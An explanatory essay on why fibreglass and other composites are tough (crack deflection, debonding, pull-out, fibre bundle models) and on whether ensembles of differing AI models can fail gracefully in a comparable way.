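# Fibre-composite toughness and the failure of diverse AI model ensembles

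## Composites, ensembles and what it means to fail gracefully

A fibre composite is a solid made of thin fibres and a second material, the matrix, which fills the space between them and holds them in place. In fibreglass, the fibres are glass and the matrix is a plastic resin. Both materials are brittle, but fibreglass is tough, meaning that it is hard to break. An ensemble of AI models is a set of models with a rule for combining their answers to the same question into one. Every model in the set makes mistakes. The question is whether an ensemble of deliberately different models can be dependable for a reason comparable to the one that makes fibreglass tough, or whether the similarity is only in how we describe them.

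### Strength and toughness

Strength is the stress at which a material breaks. Stress is force divided by the area that carries it, usually measured in megapascals (MPa), or millions of newtons per square metre. Toughness, or work of fracture, is the energy needed to drive a crack through a unit area of the material, in joules per square metre. People often confuse the two in everyday speech. Ritchie (2021) points out in *Toughening materials* that, in many materials, more of one largely means less of the other.

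Glass fibre is much stronger than structural steel. Hu's course material, *Amorphous Materials*, lists their strengths as 4,890 MPa and 550 MPa. Ordinary glass is far weaker than the fibre. *Brittle Fracture*, a Cambridge teaching package from DoITPoMS, gives its usual breaking stress as about 70 MPa, although it should withstand roughly 10,000 MPa if all the bonds across the break had to part at once. Instead, the bonds part a few at a time at the tip of a growing crack. Ordinary glass has many cracks that can grow, because its surface picks up invisible ones whenever it brushes against another solid.

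A crack also weakens a material more than the loss of cross-section alone would. DoITPoMS describes a test in which whole strips of paper broke at an average of 19.3 MPa. Strips with a notch in one side, which removed about an eighth of their cross-section, broke at 9.4 MPa.

The standard explanation goes back to A. A. Griffith, who around 1920 approached fracture as a matter of energy. A stretched material stores energy as a spring does. When a crack grows, the material on either side of it goes slack and releases some of that energy, in proportion to the square of the crack's length. Making the new surfaces uses up energy too, but only in proportion to the length itself. So a short crack would consume more than it releases, and it stays where it is. Past a certain critical length the balance tips, and the crack runs on with no increase in the load. Roylance (2001), in *Introduction to Fracture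 Mechanics*, gives the result in the form that engineers now use, which rearranges to

*a* = *EG* / (π*σ*²)

where *a* is the critical crack length, *E* the stiffness of the material, *G* its toughness and *σ* the stress on it. Strength does not appear in the formula at all. The table takes toughness and stiffness from Roylance and works out the critical length at a stress of 50 MPa.

| Material | Toughness (J/m²) | Stiffness (GPa) | Critical crack length at 50 MPa |
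|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 7 | 70 | 0.06 mm |
| Glass-fibre composite | 7,000 | 7 | 6 mm |
| Mild steel | 12,000 | 210 | 32 cm |

These crack lengths are rough estimates, especially for the composite, because the formula assumes a material with the same properties throughout and in every direction. But the differences are large enough to hold despite this imprecision. An inspector can find a 32-centimetre crack in a steel plate, but nobody will find a 0.06-millimetre crack in a window.

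Glass is brittle. It breaks with hardly any permanent change of shape, and nearly all the energy of the break goes into severing bonds along the crack. Mild steel is ductile, so the metal near the crack tip flows, which blunts the tip and absorbs a great deal of energy. Ductility is the most common route to toughness, but the treatments that make a steel stronger tend to hinder the flow. Designers generally accept lower strength to keep the toughness. Launey and Ritchie (2009), in *On the fracture toughness of advanced materials*, observe that bridges, ships and nuclear pressure vessels are made of materials with comparatively low strength and high toughness.

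### Fibre, matrix and interface

Fibreglass is tough even though both its ingredients are brittle, which Gordon calls a paradox in *The New Science of Strong Materials*. He notes that the fibres are chemically and physically no different from bulk glass, and that the resin is very nearly as brittle. Yet the composite in Roylance's table is a thousand times tougher than glass, so the gain has to come from how the fibres and resin are arranged.

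The fibres carry most of the load. They are usually glass, carbon or aramid (the polymer family that includes Kevlar). DoITPoMS attributes the strength of ceramic fibres to the removal of flaws, and that of polymer fibres to the alignment of their molecules. The matrix, which carries little load itself, is most often a resin such as epoxy or polyester, though it can be a ceramic or a metal. *Matrix materials*, a teaching page from the University of New South Wales, lists its functions as binding the fibres, distributing the load among them, protecting their surfaces from damage, and keeping them apart so that a crack in one does not simply continue into the next.

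The interface is where fibre and matrix meet. Princeton's *The Fiber-Matrix Interface* describes a one-centimetre cube of composite in which fibres 25 micrometres thick fill 60 per cent of the volume. The cube's outer surface measures 6 square centimetres, while the interfaces inside it total about 940 square centimetres, so any crack that crosses the cube meets many of them. The composite gets its toughness there, as cracks turn aside along the interfaces and fibres slide out of the matrix against friction. The best bond strength is not obvious. The UNSW page recommends a strong bond, whereas Ritchie describes a ceramic composite whose makers coat the fibres with boron nitride to weaken the bond.

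### Models, members and votes

In this comparison, an AI model is a program that takes a question and returns an answer that someone could mark right or wrong. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts using example data. A language model takes text and returns text, while an image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign".

Each model in an ensemble is called a member. In *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) counted more than 182,000 language models in one public library, Hugging Face. They sort the ways of combining models by whether it happens before any model has answered, while the models are writing, or after they have finished. Three rules for combining models cover most of what is done in practice.

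Majority voting selects the most common answer after the models have finished. It is straightforward on multiple-choice questions. Its main drawback, according to *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026), is that on open questions nobody has defined well when two differing answers count as equal. It is easy to tell that "12" and "a dozen" are equal, but hard to tell whether two paragraphs of medical advice are. Some methods avoid the problem by picking the response most similar to all the others.

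Averaging uses more information from each member than voting does. Each member typically assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the ensemble picks the answer with the highest average. Suppose three members put the probability of "yes" at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. A vote returns "no" by two to one, but the average is 0.57, so averaging returns "yes". One confident member has outweighed two doubtful ones, which is useful if its confidence is justified but dangerous if not. An ensemble of language models can average probabilities each time it generates a word or part of a word, although models with different vocabularies first need some translation between them.

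The remaining rule chooses one member for each question. A router, usually a small trained model, predicts which member will do best and sends the question there. Chen and colleagues count this as a kind of ensemble, and it is often the cheapest kind to run, but it gives only one answer per question, with nothing to check it against. A cascade is somewhere in between, with a cheap model answering first and a stronger one taking over if the first answer looks unreliable. Merging, which blends the parameters of several models into one, falls outside the definition because it leaves no separate answers to combine.

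Whatever the rule for combining the models, the fair standard for an ensemble is its most accurate member. Beating the average member is much easier, and is of little use to someone who could have run the best model alone.

Asking several models is also different from asking one model several times. Language models generally pick their words partly at random, so a user can ask one model the same question twenty times, get different answers and take a vote. Chen and colleagues describe this as equivalent to an ensemble of identical models. Voting evens out the luck of a single run, but it cannot remove a mistake that the model makes most of the time. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in seven runs out of ten, further runs only make Sydney more certain to win. Models that differ in architecture, size, training data and method might go wrong on different questions, and then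 a vote can correct some of those mistakes. Whether they do depends on their error correlation, which is how much more often two models are wrong on the same questions than chance predicts.

### Four tests of graceful failure

Engineers call a failure "graceful" when it leaves people time and room to cope. The word covers several properties, and an ensemble could have some without the others, so four of them are worth testing for separately.

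One sense of failing gracefully is that performance falls little by little as conditions get worse. An analogue car radio fails this way, hissing more and more as the car drives away from the transmitter, while a digital one plays perfectly until it goes silent. Researchers can measure this by worsening the conditions in steps, recording performance at each, and finding the largest drop between consecutive steps.

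Failing gracefully can also mean having a limited worst case. When an escalator breaks down, however suddenly, passengers can still use it as a staircase. Measuring this kind of graceful failure means assessing how bad the worst failures are, which is separate from how often they occur.

Advance warning means that a signal appears before the failure, or at least alongside it, and that a person can read the signal without already knowing the right answer. Many brake pads, for example, have a small metal tab that squeals against the disc when the pad wears thin. A useful warning must precede most failures without too many false alarms.

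Containment means that damage stays where it began. Its measure is how much else a single fault affects. For example, when a faulty kettle trips the circuit for the kitchen sockets, the lights upstairs stay on.

An ordinary window pane does badly on all four tests. It carries the full load until it breaks, it gives no warning, the crack crosses the whole sheet, and what remains is a heap of sharp pieces. The toughened glass in a car's side window breaks just as suddenly and completely, but into blunt crumbs, so it passes only the worst-case test. Roylance retells a story of Gordon's in which a crack gave warning but was not contained. A ship's cook noticed a crack in the steel deck of his galley. His superiors told him not to worry, and he began painting the date on the floor each time rough weather lengthened the crack. Eventually it reached its critical length and the ship broke in two.

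The same separation is possible in AI systems. For example, two systems might read handwritten prescriptions for a pharmacy from scans of varying quality. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean scans | 99% | 90% |
| Correct with slight blur | 99% | 85% |
| Correct with heavy blur | 98% | 80% |
| Correct with very heavy blur | 40% | 75% |
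| Average of the four | 84% | 82.5% |
| Worst error in a dose | 1 milligram | ten times the dose |
| Flags doubtful scans before accuracy drops | yes | no |
| Forms that one misreading spoils | that form and the next dozen | that form only |

System A fails the test of slow decline, because its accuracy collapses between one level of blur and the next. It also fails on containment, because it carries its guesses about a doctor's handwriting from one form to the next. It passes on the worst case and on warning. System B has the opposite result on all four tests. Which system a pharmacist should prefer depends on what happens after a misreading, such as whether someone checks the flagged forms and whether a tenfold dose would reach the patient.

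Average accuracy doesn't show whether a system fails gracefully. System A has a slightly higher average but fails two of the tests. Similarly, an ensemble that scores higher than its best member may have gained all its extra points on easy questions, and may fail on hard ones as abruptly as that member does. The average also depends on how often each condition occurs. If 97 scans in a hundred are clean and each grade of blur accounts for one, the averages become 98.4 per cent for System A and 89.7 per cent for System B, even though neither system has changed and System A still misreads six in ten of the worst scans.

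## How fibres stop a crack and absorb energy

We can see how the interfaces make fibreglass tough by following one crack through a bar whose fibres all run lengthwise. A machine pulls the bar's ends apart, and a small crack in the resin at one side starts to grow across the bar, towards the first fibre.

### Why a crack in glass keeps going

In a bar of plain glass, nothing would stop the crack. Past its critical length, 0.06 mm at a stress of 50 MPa, it releases more energy than it uses. At 0.12 mm it releases twice the energy it uses, and at 6 mm a hundred times as much. This growing surplus speeds up the crack, which is why a window breaks all at once.

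Engineers often write Griffith's condition with a quantity *K*, which combines the stress *σ* and the crack length *a*. The crack runs when *K* reaches a critical value, given in DoITPoMS's *Toughness of composites and fibre pull–out* as

*K* = *σ*√(π*a*) = √(*EG*)

*K* is a poor guide to energy because it equals √(*EG*), where *E* is stiffness and *G* is toughness. With Roylance's figures, the critical *K* is 0.7 MPa√m for glass and 7 MPa√m for glass-fibre composite. The composite takes a thousand times as much energy to break, but its *K* is only ten times as high.

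A running crack can still stop if *G* rises as the crack advances. *G* never rises this way in glass, but it can in a composite, where the rise begins at the interface.

### How a weak interface turns the crack aside

A stiff fibre hinders a crack before the crack reaches it. *Competition between deflection and penetration at an interface* (Martin, Poitou and colleagues, 2008) modelled a single fibre inside a cylinder of matrix, with a crack in the matrix a tiny distance from the fibre. When the fibre was stiffer than the matrix, the energy available to the crack fell towards zero as the gap closed. Glass is about twenty times as stiff as epoxy, so a crack in epoxy needs a higher load to cross the last part of the gap to a glass fibre.

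Gordon and his colleague J. Cook described in 1964 how the crack stresses the interface. The lines of force between the two ends of the bar bend round the crack tip. Like a taut rope bent round a post, they pull towards the inside of the bend, which is back towards the crack, and the material further ahead holds them in place. So the material just ahead of the tip is in tension across the bar as well as along it. This sideways tension is zero at the tip, because the empty crack behind it provides nothing to pull against, and peaks a short distance ahead.

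The sideways tension can pull open an interface that runs lengthwise through that spot. If the interface opens, the crack runs into a gap at right angles to its path, which blunts the crack's sharp tip and lowers the stress on the fibre beyond. Martin and colleagues list several experiments, on brittle composites and on layered models of them, in which the interface opened before the crack reached it.

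In a material that is equally stiff in all directions, the peak sideways tension is about a fifth of the peak tension along the bar. The textbook rule comes from this ratio. DoITPoMS states the rule in terms of strength, saying that the crack turns aside if the interface is less than 20 per cent as strong as the fibre.

In 1970, Anthony Kelly gave a much stricter figure for carbon fibres in epoxy. He expected the material to split along its fibres only if the interface was about one fiftieth as strong as the composite. The main reason for the difference is that carbon–epoxy is far stiffer along its fibres than across them, which weakens the sideways tension. In the standard solution for a sharp crack, the sideways tension ahead of the tip falls with the square root of the ratio of the two stiffnesses, so in a composite 25 times stiffer lengthwise than crosswise, it is a fifth of what it would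 be in an ordinary solid. Kelly also compared the interface with the whole composite, which is weaker than its fibres.

Suppose the carbon fibres have a strength of 4,000 MPa and the composite 2,000 MPa. Under the textbook rule, the interface could be as strong as 800 MPa and still deflect a crack. That is far stronger than any epoxy, so every carbon–epoxy composite would deflect cracks. Under Kelly's rule, the limit is only 40 MPa, which a good bond can exceed.

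Another way to predict the crack's path is to compare energies, as He and Hutchinson did in *Crack deflection at an interface between dissimilar elastic materials* (1989). A crack that has reached the interface can either continue into the fibre or turn along the interface. Each path releases a certain amount of energy per unit of area and uses up a certain amount. The crack turns if

*G*(interface) / *G*(fibre) < energy released by turning / energy released by going straight on

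For a crack that meets the interface between two equally stiff materials at right angles, the right-hand side is about one quarter. DoITPoMS's *Crack deflection* gets 1/(2π), or about 0.16, from a simpler derivation. The simulations in *A unified sharp-diffusive phase-field model for bulk and interfacial cohesive fracture* (2026) test cases on either side of the threshold. Theory predicts that a crack will go straight through an interface with 0.95 of the surrounding material's toughness and turn along one with 0.25. The materials' directional properties matter less here than in Kelly's calculation. According to *Crack deflection at an interface between two orthotropic media*, which treats materials whose properties vary with direction, the energy condition depends almost entirely on the relative stiffness of the two materials.

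An interface opens only if the stress is high enough to separate the two materials and the energy released is enough to create the new surfaces. Martin and colleagues applied both conditions and found that an interface with low toughness does not always deflect a crack, because it may still be too strong to open.

The same pair of conditions helps to explain why cracks do not cut through glass fibres. *Phase field fracture predictions of microscopic bridging behaviour of composite materials* (Tan and Martínez-Pañeda, 2022) simulates glass-fibre composites in which the glass has a toughness of 13.5 J/m² and the interface at least 125 J/m². On energy alone, the crack should enter the glass. But a thin glass fibre has few flaws and is extremely strong. Martin and colleagues calculate that a crack enters a strong but brittle fibre only at a higher load than the energy condition suggests, so the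 interface can fail first.

Turning a crack aside along a weak joint does not always stop it, and the result can depend on where the joint leads. In *Crack arrest through branching at curved weak interfaces*, Aranda, García and colleagues (2020) cut 14 acrylic plates along an arc, glued the halves together with the same epoxy, and pulled each plate until a crack ran into the joint. In the seven plates whose joint bulged towards the crack, the crack split into two branches that ran the whole length of the joint, and the plate immediately broke in two. In the other seven, where the joint curved round the crack, the two branches grew mostly steadily, and the plate carried a significantly higher load before a new crack left the joint and broke it.

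In the fibreglass bar, the interface runs parallel to the pull, so a crack that follows it releases little energy and soon stops.

### Debonding, bridging and pull-out

The crack in the resin now passes round the fibre and continues behind it, leaving the fibre whole. As the crack opens, it stretches the fibre that crosses the gap. The stretched fibre tends to slide against the resin on either side, and the interface fails along its length, starting from the crack, in a process called debonding. King notes in *Failure in composite materials* that interfaces in polymer composites usually fail this way, by shear, when a fibre breaks.

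Debonding spreads the stretch over a longer piece of fibre, which lets the crack open further before the fibre breaks. Until then, the fibre bridges the crack, holding its faces together and reducing the stress at its tip. As the crack grows, more fibres bridge it, and extending it takes more energy. Engineers plot this rising resistance as an R-curve, which levels off when the oldest bridges fail as fast as new ones form.

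A single figure for toughness is therefore a simplification. Tan and Martínez-Pañeda point out that the R-curve is a property of the material only when the bridged zone is much smaller than the test piece. When the two are similar in size, the curve also depends on the shape of the piece.

Eventually the bridging fibre breaks. The stress on it is highest between the faces of the crack, so a perfectly uniform fibre would break there and leave nothing to pull out. Real fibres have flaws scattered along them, so a fibre often breaks at a weak point some way inside the resin. King adds that the weakest points of neighbouring fibres are unlikely to lie side by side. One fibre might break 20 micrometres above the crack and the next 70 micrometres below it.

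As the crack opens, it has to pull the fibre's broken end out of its socket against friction, a process called pull-out. Pull-out requires the earlier steps to occur in the right order. *Interfacial debonding versus fiber fracture in fiber-reinforced ceramic composites* states that, in ceramics, the interface has to debond before the fibre breaks.

### How much energy pull-out absorbs

The pull-out energy follows from three assumptions: friction between fibre and matrix is a constant *τ* per unit of contact area, every fibre has the same radius *r*, and the distances from the crack to the fibre breaks are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, *L*.

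Take one fibre that broke at a distance *x* from the crack. When a length *u* of it has already slid out, a length *x* − *u* is still in the socket, with a surface of 2π*r*(*x* − *u*). The force needed to keep it moving is *τ* times that surface. Adding up the force over the whole slide, from *u* = 0 to *u* = *x*, gives the work for this fibre:

work = π*rτx*²

The average of *x*² between zero and *L* is *L*²/3, so the average fibre absorbs π*rτL*²/3. If fibres fill a fraction *f* of the composite, each unit of area contains *f*/(π*r*²) of them. Multiplying the two gives

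*G* = *fτL*² / (3*r*)

Suppose half the composite is fibre, the friction is 20 MPa, the fibres have a radius of 5 micrometres, and the deepest breaks are 0.1 mm from the crack. Then *G* is about 6,700 J/m². The table compares this with the energy the same composite could absorb in other ways. The debonding figures use DoITPoMS's formula, *f* × *L*/*r* × the toughness of the interface.

| Process | Energy (J/m²) |
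|---|---|
| Crack straight through glass and epoxy, no debonding | 12 |
| Debonding, if the interface toughness is 10 J/m² | 100 |
| Debonding, if the interface toughness is 120 J/m² | 1,200 |
| Pull-out | 6,700 |

The top row is the average of Tan and Martínez-Pañeda's values of 13.5 J/m² for glass and 10 J/m² for epoxy. Many epoxies are tougher, up to a few hundred J/m², but pull-out still absorbs many times more energy. DoITPoMS assumes an interface toughness of 10 J/m² in its example, but a measured estimate for glass fibre in epoxy is 120 J/m². Debonding may therefore absorb more energy than textbook examples suggest, although less than pull-out does here.

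The result for pull-out is close to the 7,000 J/m² that Roylance gives for glass-fibre composite, but this doesn't prove the formula, because the result depends so strongly on *L*. Halving *L* would cut the energy to a quarter. A worked example from DoITPoMS gives a million J/m², which would require every fibre to slide out by a millimetre.

When fibreglass cracks, most of the energy goes into debonding and above all into sliding, where friction turns it into heat. Snapping the fibres absorbs very little, although a common account credits fibreglass's toughness to the thousands of strong fibres a crack has to break. DoITPoMS puts the energy absorbed by snapping at a few tens of J/m² for brittle fibres, though metal and polymer fibres, which stretch permanently before they break, can contribute a few thousand.

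Strength matters indirectly, because it limits how much of a fibre can slide. Friction over an embedded length *L* pulls on the fibre with a force of 2π*rLτ*. If that exceeds what the fibre can bear, π*r*²*σ*, where *σ* is now the fibre's strength, the fibre breaks again instead of coming out. The longest piece that can slide out is therefore *L* = *rσ*/(2*τ*). For a fibre with a strength of 2,000 MPa and the same friction and radius as before, this is 0.25 mm. If the breaks are spread evenly up to that limit, the formula for the energy becomes

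*G* = *frσ*² / (12*τ*)

which is about 42,000 J/m² in this case.

In this version, thicker fibres absorb more energy because they can slide out from greater depth, even though *r* is in the denominator of the earlier formula. Kelly found the same relationship in 1970, and warned that pull-out might absorb inconveniently little energy with fibres less than about 10 micrometres thick. DoITPoMS's *Fibres* rules out carbon nanotubes for toughening for a similar reason, despite their enormous strength.

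The other consequence is that more friction reduces the energy absorbed. Doubling *τ* doubles the friction force per unit length of fibre but halves the length that can slide. The energy depends on the square of that length, so it halves. Lowering friction increases the energy only up to a point, because with hardly any friction the matrix could not pass load to the fibres, and *L* cannot exceed the length of the fibres themselves.

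### When the bond is too strong

How strongly the fibres should bond to the matrix depends on the matrix. A tough matrix, such as a metal, can absorb energy by changing shape, and DoITPoMS recommends a strong bond to make it do so. A brittle matrix cannot do this, so the interface has to absorb the energy, and the bond should be weak. This resolves the apparent contradiction in the earlier advice, where UNSW recommended a strong bond and Ritchie described fibres coated to weaken it.

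A strong bond has advantages even with a brittle matrix. It passes load back into a broken fibre within a short distance of the break, and it helps keep the composite from splitting between its fibres. A piece without cracks can therefore be very strong. But if the bond is so strong that nothing debonds, the toughness of the glass–epoxy composite in the table drops from 6,700 to 12 J/m². Under a stress of 100 MPa, Griffith's formula gives a critical crack length of about 8 mm with pull-out and 15 micrometres without it. Since one fibre is 10 micrometres thick, a single broken fibre would almost be a critical crack. These lengths are rough, and real resins yield a little near the crack tip, but a piece like this stays strong only while it has no cracks.

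King describes the broken ends of two kinds of glass-fibre polyester. One was fairly smooth because the fibres were strongly bonded to the matrix, while the other looked like a brush, with long fibres sticking out. In a glass-ceramic reinforced with silicon carbide fibres, where the matrix is much more brittle, a strong bond also made the composite weaker. The crack ran straight through matrix and fibres together, whereas a sample with a weaker interface showed plenty of pull-out and was three times as strong.

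A composite can also lose its toughness with no change in the bond, because toughness depends on how strong the interface is compared with the fibre. King reports a glass-fibre polyester rod that broke at a low load in dilute hydrochloric acid. Acid inside the crack reached the nearest fibres and created many flaws in their surfaces, so the crack could cut through them one after another, leaving a flat break like that of a rod whose bond is too strong.

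Nor does a suitable interface guarantee a gradual break: many carbon-fibre composites fail suddenly under a rising pull.

### Silicon carbide with layers of graphite

In 1990 William Clegg and colleagues tested the effect of weak interfaces without fibres. They rolled powdered silicon carbide, a hard, brittle ceramic, into thin sheets, coated the sheets with graphite to make weak interfaces, pressed them into a stack and fired it. They broke samples with cracks running across the layers and compared them with a solid block of the same ceramic. The layered samples' *K* was more than four times as high, and the work needed to break them was well over a hundred times as great.

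These two results are consistent once *K* is converted to energy. If the stiffness is about the same, a fourfold rise in *K* means a sixteenfold rise in the energy needed to start the break. The rest of the hundredfold gain has to come while the sample is failing. A crack that has cut through one layer turns along the graphite and leaves the next layer intact, so a new crack has to start in each layer of the stack.

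*A Simple Way to Make Tough Ceramics*, by Clegg, Andrees and colleagues, reports a follow-up project that ran from 1993 to 1995. The team stacked sheets about 0.2 mm thick and fired them at 2,050 °C. The resulting material had an average strength of about 330 MPa. Its layers slid apart at a shear stress of 26 MPa in one type of test and 6 MPa in another, and the team could not explain the difference. Both figures are far below the textbook limit of a fifth of the material's strength, although that rule strictly concerns pulling an interface open, not shearing it. *Fibrous monolithic ceramics* describes a related material made of long silicon carbide cells with graphite between them. It has a similar strength, 300 to 350 MPa, and an estimated shear strength of 15 MPa along the graphite. It too breaks without sudden collapse, and notches do not weaken it unduly.

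Clegg and colleagues also tested tiles of their laminate alongside solid silicon carbide tiles in the lining of a gas-turbine combustor. A first run damaged neither kind. In a second run, with gas leaving at about 1,530 °C and ten cycles of heating and cooling, the solid tiles cracked and the laminated ones survived. This was not a clean comparison, because the solid tiles curved in two directions and the laminated ones in only one. In separate tests on plain bars, however, sudden temperature changes shattered solid samples but caused no visible cracks in laminated samples with a protective coating. Without the coating, the graphite burned away and the layers fell apart.

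Toughening increased the work needed to break the laminate, but the laminate could carry no more stress than solid ceramic. The benefit was also limited to cracks travelling across the layers, because nothing deflects a crack already running along the graphite. Clegg and colleagues note that the laminate fails gradually when bent but not when pulled from both ends. In a bent bar, the stress is highest at one face and falls towards the middle, so when a crack turns aside, the layers ahead of it are less heavily loaded. In a bar pulled from both ends, all the layers carry much the same stress, so when one breaks, the others have to take over its load while already close to their own limit. The laminate also has no fibres sliding in their sockets to hold the broken layer together.

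## Why some composites break gradually and others all at once

Toughness alone does not make a composite break gradually. Wisnom, Pimenta and colleagues (2024), in *High performance ductile and pseudo-ductile polymer matrix composites*, note that high-performance fibre composites normally break suddenly. A bar of carbon fibre in epoxy stretches in proportion to the load until it snaps, with little warning. In experiments, many-layered composites rarely weaken step by step as their layers fail in turn, although some calculations suggest they should. Replacing the epoxy with a ductile plastic does not normally help either, because the matrix around the fibres carries so little of the load.

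When a fibre breaks, other fibres take on its load. Whether the composite then fails gradually or all at once depends on which fibres receive that load and how much more they can carry.

### A bundle that shares its load equally

The fibre bundle model, which F. T. Peirce introduced in 1926 to study cotton yarn, is a drastic simplification that has no matrix. A large number of parallel fibres, *N*, run between two rigid bars, and a load pulls the bars apart. The fibres are equally thick and stiff but differ in strength, and a broken fibre carries no load. Because the bars are rigid, they stretch all the surviving fibres by the same amount, so those fibres carry equal shares of the load, a rule called equal load sharing.

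Pradhan, Hansen and Chakrabarti (2008), in *Failure Processes in Elastic Fiber Bundles*, work through a case in which the strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1. When each surviving fibre carries a load *x*, every fibre weaker than *x* has broken. That is a fraction *x* of the bundle, which leaves 1 − *x* intact. The load on the whole bundle, divided by the original number of fibres, is therefore

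load = *x*(1 − *x*)

The load rises at first, because the extra load on each surviving fibre outweighs the loss of the weakest ones. It peaks at 1/4 when *x* = 1/2, where half the fibres have broken. It then falls, because fibres break too fast for the extra load on the surviving ones to compensate.

Suppose a weight of 0.24 per fibre hangs from the bundle. The weakest 24 per cent of the fibres break immediately. The other 76 per cent now have to carry 0.24/0.76, or about 0.32 each, so the fibres with strengths between 0.24 and 0.32 break too. Each round of breaks is smaller than the one before, and the process stops with 60 per cent of the fibres intact, carrying 0.4 each. With a weight of 0.26, the rounds also shrink at first, until each one breaks only about 2 per cent of the fibres. They then start to grow, and after 14 rounds no fibre is left. Increasing the weight by about 8 per cent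 therefore raises the loss from 40 per cent of the fibres to all of them.

So even this bundle, which can lose half its fibres and still hold, collapses suddenly in the end if a fixed weight hangs from it. If a machine controls the stretch instead, the load declines along the far side of the curve and reaches zero when the strongest fibre breaks.

Hemmer, Hansen and Pradhan, in *Rupture processes in fiber bundle models*, explain the turning point by counting how many further breaks each break causes. A fibre that breaks at load *x* leaves *N*(1 − *x*) survivors to share that load, so each of them gains *x*/[*N*(1 − *x*)]. Multiplying this gain by *N* gives the number of fibres whose strength lies within it:

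further breaks = *x*/(1 − *x*)

Each break causes an average of 0.25 further breaks at *x* = 0.2, so chains of breaks soon end, but by *x* = 0.5 the average has risen to one and a chain can go on indefinitely. If strengths are not evenly spread, the average number of further breaks per break is *xp*(*x*)/[1 − *P*(*x*)], where *P*(*x*) is the fraction of fibres weaker than *x* and *p*(*x*) is the density of strengths around *x*. When fibres have very similar strengths, *p*(*x*) is large near those strengths, so one break can set off many.

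### How different the fibres have to be

Now suppose that the weakest fibres are missing, so that strengths run evenly from *a* to 1. Nothing breaks until each fibre carries *a*. After that, the fraction still intact is (1 − *x*)/(1 − *a*), and the load per original fibre is

load = *x*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *a*)

The peak is still at *x* = 1/2. If *a* is less than 1/2, some fibres break before the peak, and the bundle can carry a rising load as they do. If *a* is 1/2 or more, the curve is already at or past its peak when the first fibre breaks, so the surviving fibres cannot hold the load and the whole bundle fails. Counting the later breaks gives the same result, because the first break causes *a*/(1 − *a*) more, which is at least one when *a* is at least 1/2.

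A composite therefore breaks gradually only if its fibres vary enough in strength. If their strengths are evenly spread, the weakest fibre must be less than half as strong as the strongest.

| Strengths of the fibres | Greatest load per original fibre | Fibres broken before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 to 1 | 0.31 | 38% |
| 0.4 to 1 | 0.42 | 17% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.50 | almost none |
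| 0.6 to 1 | 0.60 | almost none |

Discarding weak fibres makes a bundle stronger, but it then breaks with less damage beforehand. Part of the added strength comes from having better fibres on average. Roy and Ray (2014), in *Criticality in Fiber Bundle Model*, isolate the effect of variation by holding the average strength at 0.5 and changing only the spread. Failure changes from sudden to gradual when the spread widens to run from 1/3 to 2/3. A bundle of identical fibres could carry 0.5 per fibre, compared with 0.33 at the changeover and 0.25 at the widest possible spread, from 0 to 1. Greater variation therefore makes failure more gradual but reduces the bundle's strength by up to half.

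These results are averages for very large bundles. Roy and Ray also simulated bundles of a hundred to a million fibres. Even with a narrow spread of strengths, the first break did not always destroy the bundle, because sometimes no other fibre was nearly as weak as the weakest one. In those cases, a few more breaks were enough to destroy it.

The strengths of real fibres cluster around a typical value instead of spreading evenly. Engineers usually describe them with the Weibull distribution, whose index is higher the more alike the fibres are. Under equal sharing, the fraction of fibres that break before collapse is 1 − e^(−1/index), which is 18 per cent for an index of 5 and under 10 per cent for an index of 10. More uniform fibres therefore collapse after a smaller fraction has broken, although there is no sharp threshold because a Weibull distribution always includes a few very weak fibres.

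Fibres can differ in ways other than strength. *Failure process of fiber bundles with random misalignment* (2024) reports that failure in a model bundle changes from sudden to gradual once the fibres are misaligned enough. Wisnom and colleagues describe a real material with a comparable feature, a nylon tape reinforced with wavy carbon fibres. The tape failed in steps because its fibres did not all reach their breaking point together. It stopped carrying load at an average stretch of 2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for a tape with ordinary fibres.

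A broken fibre can also help if it still carries some load. *Failure process of a bundle of plastic fibers* models fibres that keep a fixed fraction of their load after breaking, which roughly resembles a fibre held in its socket by friction during pull-out. Suppose the fraction is one half and the strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1. When each unbroken fibre carries a load *x*, the broken ones add *x*²/4 to the bundle's load per fibre. Under equal sharing, this raises the peak from 1/4 to 1/3, reached when two thirds of the fibres have broken. The bundle still carries 1/4 when every fibre has broken, which equals the ordinary bundle's peak load. Real pull-out adds less load, because the friction falls as the fibre slides out.

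### When the neighbours take the load

In a real composite, the matrix passes most of a broken fibre's load to the nearest fibres, whereas a rigid bar would divide it equally among all the surviving ones. Wisnom and colleagues recount that an early model by Rosen assumed equal sharing among all the fibres left at a given cross-section. It predicted that breaks would accumulate throughout a composite and that failure would be gradual. Actual composites broke suddenly, with far fewer broken fibres than the model predicted. Zweben attributed the discrepancy to the extra stress on the fibres beside a break. Once enough breaks cluster together, the fibres around them break immediately, then the fibres around those, and so on across the material.

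The extreme version of this is local load sharing, in which only the nearest survivors take over a broken fibre's load. It is easiest to follow in a single row of fibres, where the survivor on each side takes half. A fibre next to a gap of *n* broken fibres then carries

1 + *n*/2

times the ordinary load. Next to one broken fibre it carries 1.5 times as much, and next to ten it carries six times as much. Suppose the ordinary load is 0.1 and the strongest fibres in the row can bear 1. A gap of 18 puts a load of 1 on the fibre at each end, which even the strongest cannot withstand for long, since the next break raises the load again. The gap then runs the whole length of the row, even if most of the fibres in it were nowhere near breaking.

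Such a gap is unlikely at any given place, but a bigger bundle has more places where one could form. Pradhan and colleagues calculate that, with strengths spread evenly from zero, the load each fibre can bear falls in proportion to 1/ln *N* as the bundle grows. Going from a thousand fibres to a million doubles ln *N* and so halves the load per fibre, which makes the larger bundle only about five hundred times as strong. Under equal sharing it would be a thousand times as strong. But if no fibre is weaker than *a*, the load per fibre cannot fall below *a*, however large the bundle.

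A bundle can avoid this loss without perfectly equal sharing. Biswas and Chakrabarti (2012), in *Crossover behaviors in one and two dimensional heterogeneous load sharing fiber bundle*, simulated square grids in which some fibres passed their load only to nearby survivors and the rest to all survivors. Large grids kept a non-zero strength per fibre until about 53 per cent of the fibres shared locally. Past that point, the strength per fibre fell towards zero as the grid grew. Biswas and Chakrabarti connect this change with the formation of a connected patch of locally sharing fibres across the grid, which happens when they make up about 59 per cent of it. A weak spot in the patch can then bring down the grid.

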